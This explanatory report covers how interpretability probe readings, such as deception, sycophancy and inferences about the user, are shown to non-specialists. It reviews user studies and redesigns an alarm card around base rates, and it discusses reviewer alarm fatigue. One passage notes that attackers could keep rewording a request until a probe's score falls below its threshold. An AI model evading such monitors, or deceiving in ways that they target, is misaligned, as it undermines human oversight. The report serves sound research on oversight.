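| | TalkTuner, 2024 | MIT, 2025 | MIT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 80 | 246 |
| Model | LLaMa2Chat-13B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| What people saw | The chatbot's estimates of the user | Predicted traits before the chat | Predicted traits, fixed or updated each turn |
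| Separate group without readings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy of expectations with the display | Not tested | Not tested | Closer to the probe's readings |
| Trust | Depended on what the readings revealed | Higher at the end, but no greater change | Rose only without a display |

Trust depends partly on what a display shows. TalkTuner's users trusted the chatbot more when it had described them correctly and less when they found stereotypes. In the 2025 study, each person looked at a profile of a supportive chatbot they had designed. None of the profiles contained any toxicity, which would reassure most people whether or not they learned anything from it. In the 2026 experiment, people looked at chatbots that someone else had designed, and some saw notices of sudden swings in behaviour. This may be why the display didn't raise trust in that experiment, although the team did not test this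 explanation.

People may also trust a system more because its makers have opened it up for inspection. Karny and colleagues favour this explanation for the 2025 result, since people who saw the chart reported more trust but no more confidence in predicting the chatbot. The danger is that people may trust a system with a faulty gauge just as much, because it would look equally open.

*PaperTrail* (2026) found a split in the opposite direction with a different kind of interface, a tool that links claims in a chatbot's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with the tool than without it (p = .015), but they relied on its answers about as much, and their confidence did not change significantly. The paper suggests that learning the new interface may have left them too little time to edit the chatbot's text. A questionnaire about trust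 therefore can't replace a measure of what people do.

### What may explain the better result in 2026

The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. In 2025, people made their only predictions before they saw the chart, so the chart could not have improved them. In 2026, people gave ratings while they could see the display, and those ratings were scored against the display's readings, so an effect was much more likely to appear.

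The later experiment also told participants to watch how the chatbot's personality changed and to form a mental model of it. Few people chat for that purpose. The experiment had three times as many participants, a larger model and scores that tracked the requested trait levels more closely. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. The team also had not registered its hypotheses in advance, so readers can't rule out that it chose the main outcome after seeing the data.

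Newer studies of interpretability tools for non-experts have not settled the question. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that lets people view a model's predictions layer by layer and swap activations between two prompts to see which layers matter. In the study, 61 non-experts used either PatchLens or an existing teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, and then took a knowledge test. The comparison of test scores was inconclusive, but people who used PatchLens reported less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Here again, a tool changed how people worked without a clear gain in measured knowledge, though neither tool is a dashboard of trait readings.

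*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied controls without readings. Fourteen people planned everyday activities with chatbots that used steering to adjust to preferences, such as for budget or luxury restaurants. In one version people set the preference with a slider, in another they chose between sample answers before the chat, and in a third the chatbot inferred it from their replies. The results suggest that steering can match people's preferences better than prompting alone. People can benefit from such controls without understanding what the model represents, so a preference for TalkTuner's controls is not evidence that its users understand the model better.

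### What the experiments leave untested

None of the three experiments included professional reviewers. Reviewers see many conversations, get training and may later learn which alarms were correct, and this experience could make the readings more useful to them. But they also have a queue to clear, and results from people who spent ten minutes watching one chatbot can't establish how well a reviewer will judge an alarm after handling many others in the same shift.

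The models were also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and all came from the Llama family. Karny and colleagues warn that their directions, and possibly the results of their user study, apply only to Llama-3.1-8B. Most people use closed models, and only the companies that own them could run such an experiment on them.

The researchers didn't show any group deliberately wrong readings, which would have tested whether people notice errors or follow them. The closest test was the fixed chart in the 2026 experiment, which went out of date as the conversation continued. One participant used the chart to guide their ratings and judged the assistant mildly sycophantic, although the sycophancy reading had pointed strongly toward honesty on 10 of 13 turns. The participant who found the chatbot uncaring rejected the same kind of chart. The team chose these two cases because they were at opposite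 ends of the range of errors, so the cases can't show which reaction is more common.

Research on lie detection suggests that people could wrongly dismiss a "deception" gauge's warnings or become too quick to accuse. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants wrongly rejected an AI system's confident accusations of lying, even though they saw its confidence and overall accuracy. The paper also cites a 2024 study by von Schenk and colleagues in which access to a lie-detection algorithm made people accuse others more often, especially the people who chose to consult it. Both studies concerned lies told by humans, and people may react differently when the suspected liar is a chatbot.

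No one in either MIT experiment saw readings for longer than a single ten-minute chat. Karny and colleagues note that the harms they worry about most, such as emotional dependence on a companion chatbot, develop over weeks or months. Over that time, users might learn what the gauges mean or stop looking at them. They might also rely on the display and pay less attention to the chatbot's words, a risk the team raises in its ethics statement.

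## How should readings be shown to people who are not specialists?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much notice they must give before moving out of a rented flat. The chatbot answers "three months", and a card beside the reply shows "Deception 73%". A reader who knows nothing about probes will probably conclude that the chatbot is more likely lying than not. The card doesn't justify that conclusion, because both the number and the word can mean several things.

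### What "73%" could mean

The number could be the probability that the reply is deceptive, a share of the highest score in the designer's tests, or a percentile, which is the share of ordinary conversations that score lower. Existing dashboards use the percent sign in different ways. TalkTuner uses it for the probe's confidence in its guess about the user, while the 2026 MIT interface uses it for a trait's score relative to the extremes from simulated conversations. Some users pay close attention to these figures. One participant interviewed by Karny and colleagues reported comparing the percentages throughout the chat to find out which questions changed them most.

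These meanings can give very different figures for the same reading. Suppose a conversation has a raw score of 2.92, and the highest score in the designer's tests was 4. Suppose also that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains real deception, and that 80% of those conversations score at least 2.92, as do 1% of ordinary ones.

| Meaning of the percentage | Figure | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the highest test score | 73% | The score is about three quarters of the most extreme one in the tests |
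| Percentile | 99% | About 1 in 100 ordinary conversations scores this high |
| Probability of deception at this score or above | 0.8% | About 8 in 1,000 conversations that score this high contain a deception |

All three figures are correct. But a reader who takes the 73% for a probability overestimates the risk about ninetyfold.

The output of a logistic regression probe can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of the probe's training examples were deceptive, and it outputs 0.73 for a reply. Even if the reply would have a 73% chance of being deceptive when half of all replies are, that chance is only about 1 in 3,700 when 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive.

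### What the word "deception" suggests

Most people take "deception" to mean an intention to mislead. Deception probes have also responded to sarcasm and role-play, so readers would take the label to mean more than many of these probes can detect. A gauge called "knows it is being tested" has the same problem if the probe has only learned to separate test scenarios from ordinary requests. "Resembles a test scenario" would be a safer label.

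Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter in a guide for designers of AI products, explains how human-like descriptions mislead. If an app offers "automatic photo tagging", people assume it recognises their friends the way a person would, and are surprised when it misses a friend photographed from behind. Someone who sees a "deception" gauge may likewise expect it to tell a lie from a line in a play, as a perceptive listener can.

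The guide recommends telling people what a product can't do the first time they use it, but acknowledges that human-like cues can help people understand how to use a conversational product. Familiar words can help in a similar way on a gauge, since a precise label can be clumsy or hard to understand. Designers therefore have to test each label by asking readers what they think it means.

### Rebuilding the card

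The first change is to make the label describe what the probe was tested to detect. For example, if tests showed that it detects replies that contradict what the model normally asserts, the card can read "Possible conflict with the model's usual answer", with "Tested on factual questions, not on fiction or role-play" on the line below.

The dashboard should then replace the percentage with a comparison, such as "Higher than 99 in 100 ordinary conversations". It should compare each conversation with similar ones on the same service. A request for a crime story might have an unusually high reading compared with questions about tenancy law but an average one compared with other crime stories.

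On its own, this comparison makes the alarm look more serious, because many readers will take "99 in 100" to mean near certainty. The card therefore needs to show the count "About 8 in 1,000 alarms like this are real" beside it. This count gives the earlier base-rate result without requiring readers to calculate it. It is also harder to misread than a false-positive rate of 1%, which readers can easily take to mean that 99% of alarms are true.

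The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage called counts of this kind natural frequencies. In experiments published in 1995, they found that people solved problems on topics such as medical test results more often when given counts instead of percentages. The participants worked through written problems, so the result may not apply to someone who glances at a card during a chat.

Next, the card should quote the passage where the score was highest, here "You must give three months' notice". It should label this the highest-scoring passage, not the cause of the alarm, because the activation at each token also reflects earlier text. The MIT interface has a simpler link to the text. When a user selects an earlier turn on the history panel, the chat scrolls to that turn's message.

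The last two additions are the date of the latest validation and something the reader can do.

| Part of the card | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Deception | Possible conflict with the model's usual answer |
| Scope | None | Tested on factual questions, not on fiction or role-play |
| Reading | 73% | Higher than 99 in 100 ordinary conversations |
| Error rate | None | About 8 in 1,000 alarms like this are real |
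| Passage | None | Score highest at "You must give three months' notice" |
| Last validation | None | 28 September 2026, on the current model |
| Next action | None | Check the notice period in your contract |

The rebuilt card also shows that this alarm may not be worth displaying. If checking a contract takes two minutes, users will spend about four hours on checks for every real conflict they find. A designer could reasonably show the card only at a much higher threshold, or only to reviewers.

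Seven lines are too many to read at a glance. The card could open with the passage, the count and the next action, and show the rest on request, which designers call progressive disclosure. Tandon and Wang (2023), in *Surfacing AI Explainability in Enterprise Product Visual Design*, tested it on a dashboard that predicts which customers a business is likely to lose. The original dashboard summarised the model's performance as the letter "A" in a green circle. Of 15 marketers, analysts and data specialists, six didn't realise that the letter was a grade. Even after learning this, four people thought the green circle meant that the model made no errors.

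The redesign replaced the grade with a labelled accuracy score from 0 to 100. It also added plain-language notes that appeared when users hovered over a chart, and side panels with further details. In the first test, five of the 15 participants were too confused to recommend which customers should receive a coupon. With the new designs, two of 18 made no recommendation.

The test used small, separate groups and changed several features at once, so it can't show which change helped. Trust was high before and after the redesign, and all 21 people who saw a new version, including three in follow-up interviews, said they trusted the data. One marketer concluded from the extra details that they could now trust the data's accuracy and vouch for it to others. A clearer card can help people understand what a reading means without making them more sceptical of it.

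### Why people trust faulty charts

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent this kind of trust, as Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* in 2020. They gave 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company a dataset, a model that predicted people's incomes, and charts of how much each input affected the predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of them, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

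For one problem, the researchers imitated missing data that had been filled in carelessly by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age on the chart. Only four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. Another said they weren't sure why 38 had such a strong effect, but that the chart clearly showed it and it made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and gave about half of them deliberately wrong charts, which labeled the least important inputs with the names of the most important ones. People who saw the wrong charts had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable as people who saw the correct charts did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready for use. This is some of the closest evidence on how people might react to wrong readings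 on a dashboard, although the charts showed what influenced a prediction, not concept readings.

Later work suggests that beginners and experts make different mistakes. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists using one of the same tools. The novices treated its output as true, while the experts checked it against what they already knew and often dismissed it. Some experts also blamed the tool for faults in the data or the model. The novices answered 81% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74%, perhaps because the novices studied the charts more closely. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the novices understood the model better, but the experts' wrong answers still show that scepticism alone doesn't ensure that people read a chart correctly.

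Showing people how a model works can also make its errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others saw the same prediction along with how much weight the model gave to features such as floor area.

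People who saw the weights for just two features were better at guessing what the model would predict. But in the first experiment, people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model when it greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out such apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

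A probe dashboard could include a similar note, such as "This conversation is much longer than those used to test the gauge". In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. A review screen could ask reviewers to read the conversation and record a judgement before showing the score. Neither idea has been tested with probe readings, and reviewers with a long queue might rush the first judgement.

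### Scales and colours

Viewers will compare gauges that share a screen. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the charts had different axis ranges. One participant complained, but many others missed the difference and misjudged how much each input had contributed. A dashboard can avoid this by showing every gauge as a percentile, so that 99 always means about 1 in 100 ordinary conversations scores at least as high.

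Showing every gauge as a percentile doesn't make them equally valid. Even a gauge that measured nothing would place 1 in 100 ordinary conversations in its top 1%, so percentiles would not have revealed how weak the hallucination score on the 2025 MIT chart was. Designers could instead set a minimum test result and leave out any gauge that falls short. Gauges that only just pass could show a phrase such as "higher than usual" rather than "73%", which suggests too much precision. Tandon and Wang also switched one chart to whole numbers to discourage people from relying on it too much.

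Colour adds a judgement that the reading may not support. The 2026 MIT interface puts desirable traits such as empathy in a green sector, potentially harmful traits such as toxicity and romance in a red one, and stylistic traits in a grey one. If a user asks for help with a love poem, a rise in the reading for romance appears in red even though the chatbot is doing what the user wanted. The colour also doesn't show whether the reading is unusually high or how reliable the gauge is.

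Tandon and Wang's results suggest that colour directs attention well when it marks an ordered quantity, but that people can also take it as a guarantee. The green circle led some people to think that the model was perfect, while in one redesign, a scale from green to red helped people pick out the customers most likely to leave. A probe dashboard could use a strong colour for readings that need action, but no green for low readings, because a low reading doesn't show that the behaviour is absent. Each colour also needs a word or symbol beside it, since people with the most common forms of colour blindness have difficulty telling red from green.

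### How much to show

The evidence on information overload favours showing a short list of concepts. In an unplanned reanalysis of the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the weights for all eight features did worst on several measures, including the accuracy of their own price estimates. Because the analysis was unplanned, the result is only suggestive. The 2026 MIT interface had twelve wedges for just six pairs of traits.

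Viewers may assume that a short list of concepts covers everything that could go wrong. A chatbot for tenants might have one gauge for unsupported factual claims and another for agreement with whatever the user says. The display should then state that it doesn't check for manipulation or bad legal advice. Designers can limit the list to concepts for which the viewer could act on a high reading.

Non-specialists may be able to handle more technical detail than designers expect if the controls are easy to use. In the PatchLens study, Lincroft and colleagues asked non-experts what they had found difficult. PatchLens users mostly mentioned the controls, such as moving around a grid, while users of the older teaching tool mentioned unfamiliar terms and missing background knowledge. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a simpler interface might help as much as simpler content.

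A language model can also explain the display. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a web application that adds AI-written explanations to analyses of a model's internal workings. People with more experience of language models didn't score significantly better on comprehension than those with less. The explanations may have helped beginners catch up, but the lack of correlation doesn't prove it. However, Karny and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised people's trust in an AI system even when the explanations misrepresented how it worked. For a card with fixed fields, a sentence that a person has written and checked is safer than a new AI-written explanation for every alarm.

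### Unknown and uncertain readings

A gauge should be able to show that no reading is available. TalkTuner shows "unknown" at the start of a chat, when 0% or 50% would look like a measurement. "Unknown" should also look different from "not validated", because more conversation may produce a missing reading, but only new tests can validate a gauge. If grey already marks neutral traits, as in the MIT interface, designers need another way to mark missing readings.

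By default, TalkTuner shows only the most likely category for each attribute, which can hide uncertainty. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for "male" and "female", so both scores can be high or low at once. If the scores were 55% for male and 52% for female, the dashboard would show "male 55%", although the scores are nearly equal. Users have to open a menu to see the alternative. A better default would be to keep showing "unknown" until one category has a clear lead.

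The error count on the rebuilt card is uncertain too, mainly because nobody knows exactly how common real deceptions are. About 4 in 1,000 alarms are real if deceptions occur in 1 conversation in 20,000, and about 16 in 1,000 are real if they occur in 1 in 5,000. The card could read "Probably between 4 and 16 in 1,000 alarms like this are real". The range would help a manager who is deciding how many reviewers to hire. A chatbot user only needs to know that nearly all such alarms are false, which is true across the whole range.

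### Showing change over time

The 2026 MIT interface has a separate history panel because a single gauge can't show both the current state and how it came about. The interface also shows notices about the trait that has changed most. Karny and colleagues added these to counter change blindness, people's tendency to miss changes when several things on a screen move at once.

A rule that highlights only the largest change can miss slow drift. Suppose the sycophancy reading rises by 0.05 on each of ten turns, while the empathy reading alternately rises and falls by 0.1. Every notice will be about empathy, even though empathy ends where it began and sycophancy has risen by 0.5, half the length of its wedge. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the notices compare only the two latest turns and suggest describing changes over the whole conversation.

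The rule also selects a trait even if every trait has barely changed. A notice would be more informative if it appeared only when a trait changed more than it usually does between turns in ordinary conversations. On a chart covering weeks or months, the designer should break the line wherever the developer has updated the model or the probe. Otherwise a manager could mistake a change in measurement for a change in behaviour.

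### Alarms that people learn to ignore

If 8 in 1,000 alarms are real, a reviewer has about a 45% chance of handling 100 alarms without finding a real one. After 100 false alarms, dismissing the next one unread may seem reasonable. Hospitals call a similar problem alarm fatigue. Patient monitors go off so often for harmless reasons, such as a loose sensor, that staff can become slow to respond or silence the alarms.

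It is unknown how far the comparison with hospital alarms holds for probe alarms. Nurses hear alarms while they are busy with other tasks, whereas a reviewer works through a queue and expects to read each case. A nurse can also check an alarm by looking at the patient, but a reviewer may never find out whether the model deceived anyone.

Designers can reduce the problem by letting fewer alarms interrupt people. A system could log moderately high scores, send higher ones to a text classifier or a review queue, and interrupt someone only when a large share of such alarms turn out to be real. The review screen can also show how similar alarms turned out, for example "2 of the last 200 were real, and both concerned prices". This gives reviewers a reason to check prices more carefully. It could also make them careless about everything else, so operators still need to include cases with known answers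 to measure what reviewers miss.

### Readings about the user

Readings about the user raise privacy questions that readings about the chatbot don't. A model's inference that someone has a low income may influence a reply without leaving a separate record. Once a probe extracts that inference and a server stores it, the operator has a record about that person, which may be wrong. Some participants in the TalkTuner study worried about this kind of privacy risk, but one pointed out that without the dashboard they wouldn't have known how much the chatbot might infer about them.

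Careful wording can make an error less hurtful. "The chatbot may be answering as if you were a woman" is better than "Gender: female" because it describes the chatbot's behaviour, while the label sounds like a statement about the person. The word "may" is necessary because the reading probe might not track what the model acts on. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues worried that a wrong gender reading would hurt a man whose friends mock him as feminine. Hiding such readings until the user chooses to see them would avoid some of this discomfort.

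Users also need a way to correct a reading without disclosing more about themselves. A "don't use this" button in TalkTuner would spare people with low incomes from selecting "low", but designers would have to check that it removes the attribute's influence on the answers. Corrections can be valuable even when they make answers more stereotyped. For example, the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses would have welcomed clothing advice based on his actual gender.

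By default, only the user should see these readings. A reviewer investigating a dangerous request rarely needs the model's guess about the user's education, and an employer who provides a chatbot shouldn't receive such guesses about its staff. An auditor may need the readings to check whether the chatbot treats groups differently. In that case, the operator can recruit volunteers who state their own attributes, or provide totals for groups large enough that nobody can identify an individual.

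### Executives, auditors and chatbot users

These three groups make different decisions, so a single dashboard is unlikely to suit all of them.

| Reader | Decision | Default display | Raw readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Whether to release, restrict or pause a system | Confirmed incidents, their trend, and any gauges that are not validated | No |
| Outside auditor | Whether the operator's claims are correct | Test results, thresholds, changes to the system, and cases with and without alarms | Yes |
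| Chatbot user | Whether to rely on a reply | The passage in question and a way to check it | On request, for some gauges |

An executive can't do much with the news that the average deception reading has risen from 0.31 to 0.34. The chatbot may have become less honest, users may have started to write more fiction, or an update may have shifted the scores. Someone with access to the conversations has to find out which explanation is right, and the executive needs that finding.

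A summary for executives that leaves out the raw readings should still include the error rates and the name of the person who investigated the incidents, so that executives aren't asked to trust the specialists blindly. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), a study of data science projects at a company, describes how specialists can come to ask for that kind of trust. The data scientists explained in general terms how an algorithm worked, but few of the business staff found this useful. Members of the data science team then stressed how important the results were and played down the need to understand the models.

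An auditor needs the raw readings because the operator made all the choices about how to turn them into a gauge. With the original scores and texts, the auditor can set a different threshold, test the probe on new prompts or compare error rates between groups of users. The auditor's sample has to include conversations that raised no alarm, since any cases the probe missed will be among them.

The case for hiding raw readings is strongest for chatbot users. Few of them can check a score, and most alarms about rare events will be false. Some users are also attackers, who could use the score from a probe for cyberattack requests to keep rewording a request until it fell below the threshold. An instruction such as "Check the notice period in your contract" gives ordinary users what they need without revealing the score.

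The main objection to withholding readings from users is that the operator decides what they may know about a system that influences them. The 2026 MIT experiment did not establish whether seeing the readings helps users understand a chatbot's behaviour. For traits such as sycophancy, a reasonable compromise is to offer the readings on request, with their error rates. Users should always be able to see readings about themselves, because they can often tell when these are wrong.
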